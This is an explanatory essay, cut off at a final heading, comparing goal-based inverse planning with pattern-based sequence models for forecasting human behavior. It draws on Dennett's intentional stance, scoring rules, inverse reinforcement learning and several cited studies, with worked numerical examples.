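# Does forecasting human behavior require modeling human goals?

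## Two ways to predict what a person will do

Forecasting human behavior means assigning probabilities to what a person will do next, given their situation and past actions. Self-driving cars need such forecasts for the pedestrians around them, as do service robots and surveillance systems. *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (Rudenko, Palmieri and colleagues, 2019) surveys the methods engineers have built for all three. Other researchers forecast which of two gambles a person will take, or which move a chess player will make.

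A woman is walking toward a street corner at eight in the morning. The railway station is to the left and a row of shops is to the right. One forecaster notices her suitcase and pace, concludes that she probably wants to catch a train, works out which way someone with that goal would walk, and predicts a left turn. Another forecaster has a record of everyone who came up this street at this hour last month. Seven in ten of those who carried luggage and walked at her speed turned left, so this forecaster also predicts a left turn, without inferring why she would make it.

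The first forecaster is a goal-based predictor, which infers a goal and derives the next action from it. The second is a pattern-based predictor, which maps past behavior and context directly to the next action and has no built-in variable for goals. Rudenko and colleagues sort the engineering literature in much the same way. Their "planning-based" methods estimate where a person is likely to be going and compute paths there, while their "pattern-based" methods learn typical paths from recorded ones. Rudenko and colleagues also include "physics-based" methods, which use explicit equations to project a person's current motion forward. The simplest of these don't use goals either.

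The question is whether forecasting people well requires representing their goals, as the first method does, or doing something that amounts to it. Hardly anyone in this literature doubts that people have goals. Rudenko and colleagues, for example, assume from the start that the people under observation move toward goals in a non-erratic way, because the prediction problem would otherwise be much harder or even ill-posed.

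### Goals, rewards and policies

A goal is a state of affairs that a person is trying to bring about in a given situation, such as being on the 8:15 train. Values are what the person cares about across situations and would endorse on reflection. Goals and values can conflict, as when she hurries to a job that she thinks she ought to leave. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, draw a similar distinction in their account of how people understand each other's actions. They describe general preferences that hold across situations and goals that arise in each new one. Unlike values as defined here, those preferences need not be ones the person would endorse on reflection.

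A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, one line of a policy might be "At this corner, left with probability 0.7, right with probability 0.3." A complete policy would describe everything a person does without including the reasons. A reward function assigns numerical scores to states or actions to formally represent what an agent wants. For example, it might add points for being on the train and subtract a small amount for every minute of walking.

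*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$, which together produce the policy: $p(R) = \pi$. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, and it includes all the person's competence, errors and biases. If the woman walks past a shortcut, the explanation may lie in $R$ (she likes the longer street) or in $p$ (she forgot the shortcut was there).

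### Scoring a forecast

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of cases in which the person took the action the forecaster rated most likely. It is easy to interpret but ignores how confident the forecaster was, so "left, 51 percent" and "left, 99 percent" get the same credit.

Negative log-likelihood uses the probabilities themselves. If the forecaster gave probability $q$ to the action that happened, the penalty is $-\log q$, averaged over all cases. The penalty is near zero when the forecaster gave the event a probability near one, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Suppose that seven in ten walkers really do turn left at the corner, and that three forecasters each announce a fixed probability (with natural logarithms):

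| Probability given to "left" | Accuracy | Penalty if left | Penalty if right | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70% | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.76 |
| 0.7 | 70% | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 0.6 | 70% | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.63 |

The three forecasters are equally accurate, but the average penalty is lowest for the one whose number matches the true frequency. This result holds beyond the example because the logarithmic score is strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper when a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the distribution that the outcome comes from, and strictly proper when no other report does as well. The forecasting platform Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). Some papers define the score so that higher is better,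 but for negative log-likelihood, lower is always better.

Forecasts of a whole walking path usually also need a measure of the distance between the predicted path and the true one. *Goal-driven Long-Term Trajectory Prediction* (Tran, Le and Tran, 2020) trains one part of its model with a negative log penalty on the walker's destination and another part on this distance.

How well a forecast scores is also not quite the same as how useful it is. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) describes an early version of a driving simulation in which a robot car came up behind a human driver and tried to get the driver to move over. Most wrong predictions still had the human leaving the lane, so most led the robot to the correct plan. Forecasting errors did little harm to the robot's performance until the researchers redesigned the task.

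### The identity that links the two methods

Write $h$ for the history (everything the forecaster has observed so far, surroundings included), $a$ for the next action and $g$ for a goal. Then

$$P(a \mid h) = \sum_{g} P(g \mid h)\, P(a \mid g, h).$$

For each goal the person might have, the forecaster multiplies the probability of that goal by the probability of the action if the person had it, then adds the results. Suppose the forecaster thinks the woman at the corner is heading to the station with probability 0.75 and to the shops with probability 0.25, and that a person heading to the station turns left with probability 0.9 and a shopper with probability 0.1. The probability that she turns left is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

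Baker and colleagues use a version of this formula to predict future actions. They get the first factor from Bayesian inference over goals and the second from a model of planning. Tran and colleagues write the same sum over the places where a pedestrian might leave the scene. A goal here is only a patch of pavement at the edge of the camera's view, which is a limited but workable definition. Because sampling a path for every destination would take too much computation, they feed a single blended representation of the likely destinations into the path forecast instead of computing the sum.

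The identity is just the law of total probability. It holds for any variable that sorts people into exclusive and exhaustive groups, even shoe size, so it isn't evidence that goals are the right variable to use. The substantive assumption of a goal-based predictor is in the second factor. In Baker and colleagues' version, once the observer knows the person's goal and surroundings, the person's earlier steps provide no further information about the next one. If this is roughly true, goals are a very compact summary of the past, but it is false to the extent that people also act from habit.

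A forecaster can estimate the left side of the identity without using the right side. The one with last month's records got 0.7 by counting. The two forecasters would earn the same score on this walker and on every other walker for whom their numbers agree, so their scores on those cases could not show which of them had used goals. More than one set of goals also gives 0.7. For example, if walkers are split evenly between the station and the shops, with left-turn probabilities of 0.95 and 0.45 (many of the shoppers stop for coffee by the station first), the overall probability of a left turn is still 0.70.

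The formula also shows when a prediction does not depend on the person's goal. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone stepping into a crosswalk. An observer can predict what happens next from the ordinary routine of crossing a road, without inferring where the person is ultimately headed. In the formula, $P(a \mid g, h)$ is about the same for every destination, so the weights on the destinations make almost no difference to the sum.

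The two methods give different forecasts when conditions change. Suppose roadworks close the pavement on the left, so that people bound for the station have to turn right and go round the block. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a predictor learned from and those in which it is now used. The forecast based on last month's records is still 0.7. The goal-based forecaster can work out the new route, lower the left-turn probability for station-goers from 0.9 to perhaps 0.05, and forecast about 0.06 before anyone has walked past the barrier. *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, a robotics paper, claims this kind of advantage for a model of walkers who act efficiently to reach their destinations. The advantage depends on having the goals and the planner about right, and on the roadworks not changing who comes up the street.

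### Four questions in the word "require"

Asking whether forecasting requires modeling goals can mean asking whether predictors with an explicit goal variable forecast better than predictors without one. Answering that requires comparing the two on the same people with the same data, and there is no reason to expect the same answer for every task. The better method may also depend on whether there are fifty recorded examples or fifty million.

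The question can also be whether it is possible to forecast behavior well without an explicit model of goals. A single good pattern-based predictor is enough to show that it is, even if goal-based predictors do better on average.

A large neural network trained only to predict a person's next action might come to represent goals anyway, because doing so lowers its error. It would then compute something like the right side of the identity, even though nobody built in a variable for goals. Forecast scores alone cannot show whether this has happened. Researchers have to examine the network's internal activity, or change the conditions in ways that would cause a predictor that doesn't represent goals to make errors.

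The last question is whether a predictor's representations of goals, if it has them, amount to human values, and whether anyone could use them, for instance to steer an AI system toward what people care about. Knowing that the woman is heading for the station is very different from knowing what she would endorse on reflection. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who knows a person's policy perfectly, so that no further observation could improve the forecasts, and show that the person's reward function is still undetermined.

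Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. For example, it is quite possible that good forecasts do not require goal models, that trained predictors represent goals anyway, and that these representations are useless as a statement of anyone's values.

### Dennett's intentional stance

The classic case for using goals to predict behavior comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), which describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. A forecaster taking the physical stance uses the thing's physical makeup and the laws of physics. A forecaster taking the design stance assumes that the thing will do what it was designed to do. Most people predict an alarm clock this way, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it, though predicting a clock pumped full of liquid helium would require the physical stance. A forecaster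 taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals.

Dennett gives rules for filling in the details. The predictor assumes the agent believes the truths that its experience has made available and that bear on its interests, and that it has the basic desires, such as survival, food and comfort. The predictor also starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward as circumstances require. None of this involves looking inside the agent's head, and Dennett holds that only successful predictions can confirm that the beliefs and desires are there. He counts anything whose behavior the strategy predicts reliably and in many cases as a believer in the full sense.

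The intentional stance risks treating everything as an agent. A lectern, for example, behaves exactly like an agent that thinks it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there. Dennett answers that this description doesn't help predict what the lectern will do, because everyone already knew it would stay put and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. The stance does help predict what people will do, though its forecasts are often coarse. A forecaster using it can't pick out a chess player's next move, but can narrow the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering. Negative log-likelihood measures this kind of success better than accuracy does. Going from thirty equally likely moves to six lowers the penalty from 3.4 to 1.8, even though the forecaster's single best guess is still wrong five times in six.

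The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a harder objection. He imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict every human movement from the motions of particles, without considering beliefs or desires, and asked whether people would then have beliefs only from the point of view of less capable observers. Dennett replies that the Martians could predict the exact finger movements of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors. But they would miss a real pattern if they did not see that countless other movements, by other people too, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

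Dennett also imagines a contest in which a human and the Martian predict what will happen after a phone call. A woman answers the phone, and her side of the call makes clear that her husband is bringing the boss to dinner within the hour and will pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will stop in the drive with two people in it, one of them holding a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after computing an enormous number of physical interactions, and cannot understand how the human managed it with so little information.

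Ten years later, Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, explained more exactly what makes such a pattern real. His example is a grid of 900 black and white dots that form vertical bars, with some stray dots as noise. Sending the grid dot by dot takes 900 bits, but describing the bars and then listing the exceptions can take fewer. A pattern exists in the data whenever some description is shorter than the dot-by-dot one. Descriptions of people in terms of beliefs and desires pass this test easily because they are far shorter than physical descriptions. Anyone can predict that a person will duck when a brick comes at them, while it would be hopeless to make the same prediction by tracing the photons to the eye and the signals to the muscles.

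The argument does not show that forecasting requires modeling goals in principle, since the Martians predict perfectly without doing so. It shows that their method lacks economy and generality. It also compares the intentional stance with physics, which is a weak rival in practice. A pattern-based predictor trained on millions of recorded choices is a different kind of rival, because it uses the same observable behavior as the human listener and doesn't model particles. In his 1981 essay, Dennett allows that other strategies for predicting behavior may turn up some day, and calls the intentional strategy the only one "we all know now".

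The point about compression gives some reason to expect goals inside trained predictors. If describing people by their goals is far shorter than the alternatives, a learning system with limited capacity would benefit from finding that description. Whether it has done so still needs to be checked. Dennett makes a parallel distinction about people. He thinks their behavior undoubtedly shows a real pattern of belief and desire, but he treats the claim that their brains contain a matching pattern as a separate empirical hypothesis that may turn out false.

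Two different accounts of what a person wants can both predict her behavior well. In *Real Patterns*, two interpreters, Brown and Jones, attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to the same woman and bet on what she will do. Each wins some of the bets on which they disagree and treats the losses as noise, and both do well over the long run. Dennett holds that there may be no deeper fact about which of them has identified her real beliefs and desires. This need not matter to the bettors, but an assistant acting on the woman's behalf would have to choose between the two accounts, and it could not use the betting record to decide.

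## How inverse planning predicts behavior from goals

Inverse planning means inferring a person's probable goals and beliefs from their actions, by asking which goals and beliefs would have produced those actions. It reverses ordinary planning, in which someone starts from a goal and works out what to do. A forecaster then plans forward from the inferred goals to predict the person's next action.

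### From a list of goals to a forecast

The forecaster begins with a list of candidate goals and a prior probability $P(g)$ for each goal $g$. Suppose a walker in a long corridor may be heading for a café at one end or a library at the other. With no other information, the forecaster gives each goal a probability of one half.

The forecaster then works out how good each available action would be for a person with each goal. This takes a model of the surroundings, including where the person can move and what each move costs. Baker and colleagues used Markov decision processes, a standard formalism that lists the possible states, the actions, their results and their costs or rewards. The figures in their mazes paid 1 unit for a step north, south, east or west, $\sqrt{2}$ for a diagonal step, and 1 for standing still, since the model assumes that people want to keep making progress. The costs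 stopped at the goal. The value $Q_g(s,a)$ of action $a$ in situation $s$ is minus the total cost a person with goal $g$ can then expect to pay. The corridor allows something simpler, minus the distance that remains after the step:

$$Q_g(s,a) = -d(s_a, g),$$

where $s_a$ is the place the step leads to. If the café is ten steps away, a step toward it has value −9 and a step away from it has value −11.

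A perfect planner would always take the action with the highest value. Real people don't, so the forecaster turns values into probabilities with the Boltzmann rule, which makes better actions exponentially more likely:

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_g(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q_g(s,a'))}.$$

The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the best action. At $\beta = 0$ every action is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the best action takes nearly all the probability. Only differences in value matter, so the length of the corridor drops out. With $\beta = 0.5$, someone going to the café steps toward it with probability

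$$\frac{e^{-4.5}}{e^{-4.5} + e^{-5.5}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1}} \approx 0.731,$$

and someone going to the library takes the same step with probability 0.269.

Each observed step then changes the probabilities of the goals by Bayes' rule:

$$P(g \mid a_{1:t}) = \frac{P(g)\prod_{k=1}^{t} P(a_k \mid s_k, g)}{\sum_{g'} P(g')\prod_{k=1}^{t} P(a_k \mid s_k, g')}.$$

After two steps toward the café, the probability that the café is the goal is $0.731^2 / (0.731^2 + 0.269^2) = 0.881$. The forecaster then weights the prediction under each goal by that goal's updated probability, so the probability that the third step is also toward the café is 0.881 × 0.731 + 0.119 × 0.269 = 0.676.

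| Steps taken toward the café | Probability that the café is the goal | Probability that the next step goes that way |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.607 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.676 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.709 |

The last column can never pass 0.731, even after fifty steps in a row toward the café. Someone who simply counted those steps would by then give a much higher number. The limit is a problem here because $\beta = 0.5$ is too low for this walker. In practice, researchers fit $\beta$ to data. At $\beta = 2$, a café-goer steps toward the café with probability 0.982. But the higher value also raises the forecaster's log loss from 1.3 to about 4.0 whenever a café-goer steps back to let someone pass.

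An action is informative about a person's goal only if it is more probable under some goals than under others. In *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023) give the example of a cartoon baby who may want a candy or a cupcake. A step south suggests the candy but also fits the cupcake. To show that the baby wants the cupcake, an actor might step west, which is a less efficient route but leaves the audience in no doubt about the goal. Their software designs animations by choosing each action for what a viewer will infer from it. People who know that others are watching can also choose actions that reveal or hide their goals, and the plain Boltzmann rule accounts for neither.

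A goal inferred in one setting can be used to predict behavior in another. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe use inferred goals to predict what an agent will do in new situations or under new constraints.

### When the person is wrong about the world

So far the walker and the forecaster have known the same things. Now suppose the café is closed and the forecaster knows it. Anyone who wants coffee and knows the café is closed goes to the machine in the library instead. A forecaster who assumes that walkers know the truth will give a step toward the café a probability of 0.269 under either goal. After ten such steps, the forecaster will still give the next one a probability of 0.269, because the steps were equally unlikely under both goals.

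The remedy is to infer the walker's belief $b$ along with the goal:

$$P(g, b \mid a_{1:t}) \propto P(g, b)\prod_{k=1}^{t} P(a_k \mid s_k, b, g).$$

Suppose half of all walkers want the library, a quarter want coffee and know the café is closed, and a quarter want coffee and don't know. After a walker takes two steps toward the café, the probability that they want coffee and don't know is 0.711, and the predicted probability of another step toward the café rises to 0.598. The forecaster can also predict how the walker will respond to seeing the "closed" sign. The walker will then know about the closure, and the probability of turning back will be 0.731 under every hypothesis. Records from days when the café was open would contain few such turns.

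Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, developed a full version of this. In their example a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck on the far side, and goes back to the Korean one. The natural conclusion is that he was hoping for the Mexican truck, which isn't on campus that day. A model that assumes true beliefs cannot reach this conclusion, since no sensible planner walks toward a truck that he knows is absent. For a single action $A$, their model computes

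$$P(B, D, P, S \mid A) \propto P(A \mid B_1, D)\; P(B_1 \mid P, B_0)\; P(P \mid S)\; P(B_0, D, S).$$

Here $S$ is the real situation and $D$ is the student's desires. The percept $P$ is what he can see from where he stands, so his lines of sight determine $P(P \mid S)$. His beliefs $B$ change from $B_0$ to $B_1$ when he takes in what he sees, and he then acts on $B_1$ and $D$ according to the Boltzmann rule. The prior at the end covers every combination of starting belief, desire and situation. Even three food trucks and two parking spaces require a lot of specification, and the number of combinations grows quickly in richer settings.

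### Learning the reward function from routes

The corridor example assumes that walkers care only about distance. Drivers also care about speed, stress, fuel and awkward turns, and nobody knows in advance how they weigh these. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the reward function from observed behavior instead of assuming it. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced one of the standard methods and applied it to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh.

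They describe a path $\zeta$ by a list of feature counts $f_\zeta$, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns. The reward for the path is a weighted sum, $\theta^\top f_\zeta$, and the task is to find the weights $\theta$. Many sets of weights make the same behavior optimal, including all zeros, under which every route is as good as any other. Ziebart and colleagues therefore look for a probability distribution over paths that has the same average features as the recorded trips, $\tilde f$:

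$$\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\, f_\zeta = \tilde f.$$

Many distributions satisfy this too. They choose the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that spreads its probability as widely as the constraint allows and so adds no preferences beyond those in the features. When actions have certain outcomes, as on a road network, it has the form

$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta^\top f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)},$$

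where $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the Boltzmann rule again, applied to whole paths. To fit the weights, the method follows the gradient of the log-likelihood,

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta,$$

which is the difference between what drivers did and what the current weights predict. If real trips average six miles of interstate and the model expects four, the weight on interstate miles goes up.

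The predictions depend on whether the rule applies to whole paths or to single actions. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them begin with the same turn. The path version gives each route a probability of one third. The action version splits the probability evenly at the first turn, so the route with its own first turn gets one half and the other two get a quarter each. The split can also be different for the return trip. The drivers' preferences don't justify these differences, and in some networks the action version doesn't even give the highest probability to the route with the highest reward.

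The same weights yield a forecast of where a driver is going. For a driver who started at A and has reached B,

$$P(\text{dest} \mid \zeta_{A \to B}) \propto \frac{\sum_{\zeta: B \to \text{dest}} \exp(\theta^\top f_\zeta)}{\sum_{\zeta: A \to \text{dest}} \exp(\theta^\top f_\zeta)}\, P(\text{dest}).$$

The fraction compares the routes available from B with those available from A. Driving west makes the remaining routes to eastern destinations worse, so those destinations become less probable.

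The Pittsburgh data covered more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 drivers over 12 weeks. Ziebart and colleagues trained on a fifth of the usable trips and tested on the other 7,403, giving each model the start and end of each trip. The maximum-entropy model's most likely route overlapped with the real one for 78.8 percent of its distance, compared with 77.3 percent for the action version and 72.4 percent for a model that always predicted the fastest route. The average negative log-likelihood of a route was 6.85, compared with 7.91 for the action version. Most of the overlap came from knowing the destination and the map, and the learned preferences added about six percentage points. All the models chose routes by planning, so the result does not show how well a pattern-based predictor would have done.

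### People who plan a little, act and plan again

The Boltzmann rule assumes that a person knows the value of every action and sometimes slips in choosing among them. Many mistakes don't happen that way. People plan a few steps ahead, set off, and find out later that they needed something they walked past. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, put the errors into the planning instead. Their model of a person is a chain of three steps:

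$$g \sim P(g), \qquad p_t \sim P(p_t \mid s_t, p_{t-1}, g), \qquad a_t \sim P(a_t \mid s_t, p_t).$$

The person has a goal $g$ and follows a partial plan $p_t$. When the plan runs out, or something happens that the plan doesn't cover, the person plans again from the current position. Each round of planning has a random limit on how many future states the person considers before settling on a promising one. The search is also noisy. The person explores a state $s$ with probability proportional to $\exp(-f(s,g)/\gamma)$, where $f$ is the cost of reaching $s$ plus a rough estimate of the cost of getting from $s$ to the goal, and $\gamma$ sets the amount of noise.

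The Sequential Inverse Plan Search algorithm starts with a set of guesses, each pairing a possible goal with a partial plan. Whenever the person acts, the algorithm gives more weight to the guesses that fit the action. It extends a plan only when the person has reached the end of it, so it never has to work out a full plan for every goal in advance. From time to time it drops unlikely guesses, copies likely ones and tries some new ones. The weighted plans also forecast behavior, since each one prescribes a next action.

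In one maze, a figure wants a blue gem behind two locked doors. It picks up one key, walks on, and then turns back for another. Picking up the first key also fits a plan to get a yellow gem, so the algorithm rates yellow as more likely at first and switches to blue when the figure turns back. A Boltzmann model given the same data keeps giving yellow a high probability, because it treats the return as a series of random errors. The algorithm can also identify a goal from a plan that fails. In another example, the figure uses its first key to get closer to the blue gem, without realizing that it needs to collect the two keys at the bottom of the maze. The algorithm identifies the blue gem as the goal when the figure unlocks the first door on the way.

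Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared Sequential Inverse Plan Search with the Boltzmann model on four kinds of problem, measuring how often each ranked the true goal first. Three quarters of the way through the gem mazes, Sequential Inverse Plan Search did so in 74 percent of cases and the Boltzmann model in 33 percent, which is chance with three gems. When the goal was to spell one of five words with blocks, the figures were 91 and 56 percent. The Boltzmann model did better only on a small taxi problem with 125 states. However, much of the gap came from computation. When the researchers gave the Boltzmann model the actual paths in advance, so that it could focus its planning on the relevant states, it outperformed Sequential Inverse Plan Search at the three-quarter mark on all four problems. The test paths also came from optimal planners and from the replanning model itself. On paths from five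 human volunteers, Sequential Inverse Plan Search ranked the right gem first 79 percent of the time and the right word 73 percent of the time.

### Language models as a source of likelihoods

A language model can replace the planner. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), a person and a robot arm built a structure from colored pieces. Each saw only a flat picture of how the finished structure should look from their own side. The robot kept a probability for each picture the person might have and updated it by Bayes' rule. An exact calculation would have required solving the building problem separately for every picture. Instead, a small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, listed the moves a person with each picture would plausibly make, then rated how well the person's actual moves matched. These ratings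 served as $P(a \mid g)$.

This is a hybrid of the two methods. The goals are explicit and Bayes' rule combines the evidence, but a language model trained on patterns in text supplies the link from goal to action. The experimenters supplied the four possible goals. A language model could also propose them, which would help when nobody can list them beforehand.

Five graduate students tried the robot. They finished in 5.2 steps on average when it tracked their goals and 6.4 when the same language model planned without an explicit estimate of the goal, and all five completed the task either way. The difference favors the explicit goal variable, but it is small and based on very few people. The number of steps also measures the robot's cooperation rather than its forecasting accuracy.

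### Where the method breaks

Bayes' rule distributes probability only among the goals on the list, so if the true goal is missing, the forecaster becomes confident in a wrong one. Suppose the person in the corridor walks six steps toward the café to post a letter, then turns around and heads for the library. When she reaches the letterbox, the forecaster from the worked example gives the café a probability of 0.998. Three steps into her walk back, the forecaster still gives the café 0.953 and gives her next step only 0.29. Baker and colleagues begin their 2009 paper with a similar case, a woman who suddenly turns and runs the other way, perhaps because she has just finished an errand. They extended the basic model to include subgoals and let goals change along the way. This helps if the forecaster can think of the relevant errands, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people can pursue infinitely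 many goals, while their algorithm handles only a finite set.

Inverse planning can also require too much computation. One of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' problems involved guessing which of 20 attacks a hacker was planning, with around $10^{30}$ possible states. The Boltzmann model took about five hours to prepare and still did no better than chance, while Sequential Inverse Plan Search needed about six minutes. Even tiny worlds can require a lot of computation when there is little evidence. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for inferring a person's goal from a single snapshot, which means considering every way the person might have got there. An earlier method needed more than 300,000 simulated paths per goal on a seven-by-seven grid. The new method needed only ten because it traces paths backward from the person's position.

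The third weakness is harder to fix with better algorithms. Boltzmann noise scatters a person's choices around the best one, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that human planning departs from rationality systematically. Taxi drivers, for example, might consistently underestimate the delay at traffic lights and so use local roads too much. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning would match their average mileage by giving local roads a higher weight, treating the mistake as a preference. The forecasts would stay accurate as long as the drivers kept making the mistake. If a navigation app showed them the true delays, they would change their routes, and the model would not predict the change. A forecaster could add the misjudgment to the planner, but would have to learn of it from another source, since one cannot tell from behavior alone whether the drivers are mistaken or just like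 local roads.

### Measuring how much a goal helps

Dennett's test for attributing goals was whether doing so helps to predict behavior. Two groups of researchers have turned this into a number.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better than chance a goal predicts someone's actions. For a policy $\pi$ and a reward function $U$, which they call a utility function, their measure of maximum-entropy goal-directedness amounts to

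$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\right)\right],$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of available actions and $\pi_\beta$ is a Boltzmann policy for $U$, in a version that looks ahead over several steps. The formula picks the $\beta$ that predicts best and subtracts the score of a forecaster who guesses uniformly. In their example, a mouse can go left or right and cheese lies on one side. A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. The café-goer in the corridor would score about 0.11 per step.

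A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because $\beta$ can be negative and the mouse's behavior is just as predictable from the cheese's location. Goals that are easy to reach give low scores. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid world, the optimal policy's score fell, because many aimless policies would also have reached the target. The score also depends heavily on which goals are allowed. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if its goal can be to perform exactly the actions it performs, which is a mathematical version of Dennett's lectern problem. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining goals over outcomes rather than actions.

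Uniform guessing is a weak opponent, though. A commuter who turns left at the corner every morning out of pure habit would get a perfect score for pursuing the station. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare goals with a pattern-based alternative instead. They watch a triangle move through a grid that contains walls and four colored balloons. The "agent" hypothesis is that it is trying to reach one of the balloons and sometimes makes mistakes. The "device" hypothesis is that it reacts to what is directly in front of it and to its own last move, by a rule that the forecaster has to learn along the way. With equal priors, the probability that the triangle is an agent is

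$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{path}) = \frac{M_g(\text{path})}{M_g(\text{path}) + M_d(\text{path})},$$

where $M_g$ averages the probability of the path over all the goals and error rates, and $M_d$ averages it over all the reaction rules. The negative logarithm of either quantity equals the sum of the penalties that a forecaster using that hypothesis would have paid, step by step, so this is a direct contest between a goal-based and a pattern-based predictor.

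| What the triangle did | Total penalty, device | Total penalty, agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached a balloon by a roundabout route | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Changed balloons midway | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The agent hypothesis, which assumes a goal, predicted the triangle's moves better than the device hypothesis when the triangle headed for a balloon, even when it took 66 steps on a route that needed only 36. When the triangle moved in circles, the agent hypothesis did much worse than the device hypothesis. It did worse even than guessing uniformly among the four directions, which would have given a penalty of 34.7 over the 25 steps. When the triangle switched balloons, the agent hypothesis predicted better only because Orseau and colleagues allowed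 the goal to change. With a fixed goal, its penalty was 92.1, higher than that of the device hypothesis.

The comparison somewhat favored the goal-based predictor, which had a map, a short list that contained the right goals, and the solution to the planning problem for each of them. The pattern-based predictor had information about only one cell ahead and had to learn everything from a single path. One trained on thousands of earlier paths would start with much more information. Orseau and colleagues also consider an idealized device hypothesis that includes every computable rule and favors the shorter ones. Some of those rules are planners that pursue goals, so describing an agent as a device adds at most a fixed amount to the length of the description, however long the path. Given enough data, a pattern learner of that kind could discover goal-based prediction.

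## How pattern-based prediction works without goals

If 10,000 people walked the corridor between the café and the library and behaved as the goal-based forecaster assumed, about 3,034 would take their first two steps toward the café, and about 2,051 of those would take a third. Someone who had only a record of their steps, and didn't know there was a café, could divide 2,051 by 3,034 and get 0.676, the same forecast that inverse planning produced.

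The numbers match because the crowd already contains café-goers and library-goers in the right proportions, so the count averages over their goals automatically. But the count needs a lot of data. With 100 walkers, only about 30 would start with two steps toward the café, so the estimate would have a standard error of 8.5 percentage points. The goal-based forecaster needed no recordings, but it did need the right value of the rationality parameter $\beta$, which the count does not use.

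### From frequency tables to sequence models

A frequency table lists, for each history, the share of people who took each next action. It needs one row per history. Ten steps in the corridor can happen in 1,024 ways and twenty steps in more than a million, so most rows have no data. A Markov chain needs fewer rows because it is built on the assumption that only the current situation or the last few steps matter. A chain that uses only the last step forecasts 0.607 after any step toward the café, even the tenth in a row. A chain that uses the last two steps reaches 0.676 and stays there.

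A better shortcut is possible in the corridor because the goal-based forecast depends only on how many more steps a walker has taken toward the café than toward the library. A table with one row for each difference would match that forecast after any number of steps, but whoever builds the table has to know to count that difference.

Sequence models learn from data which information to keep from a history of events. A recurrent neural network stores this information in a fixed-length list of numbers, which it updates after every event. A transformer, the design behind current language models, computes its output from the whole history and learns how much weight to give each earlier event. Both output a probability for every possible next action.

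Behavior cloning means training a model by supervised learning to copy recorded actions. In the simplest version, which Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) describe in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, the training looks for the policy

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \sum_{(o_t, a_t)} \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t),$$

where $o_t$ is the observation at time $t$ and $a_t$ is what the demonstrator did. Maximizing this sum is the same as minimizing the negative log-likelihood of the recordings. Roboticists use such policies to control machines, but the output is also a forecast of what the demonstrator would do next. Traffic forecasting networks learn from recordings in a similar way, as does Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments.

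The formula uses only the current observation, but people don't respond only to that. Lazzati and colleagues trained models on human demonstrations of 90 simulated robot tasks. The models predicted a demonstrator's action better from the scene ten steps earlier than from the scene at the moment of the action. If the demonstrators had reacted only to the present scene, it would have predicted their actions at least as well. People seem to act with a delay, which a planner that responds instantly to the current state will miss even if it has the right goal.

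### How far past movement predicts future movement

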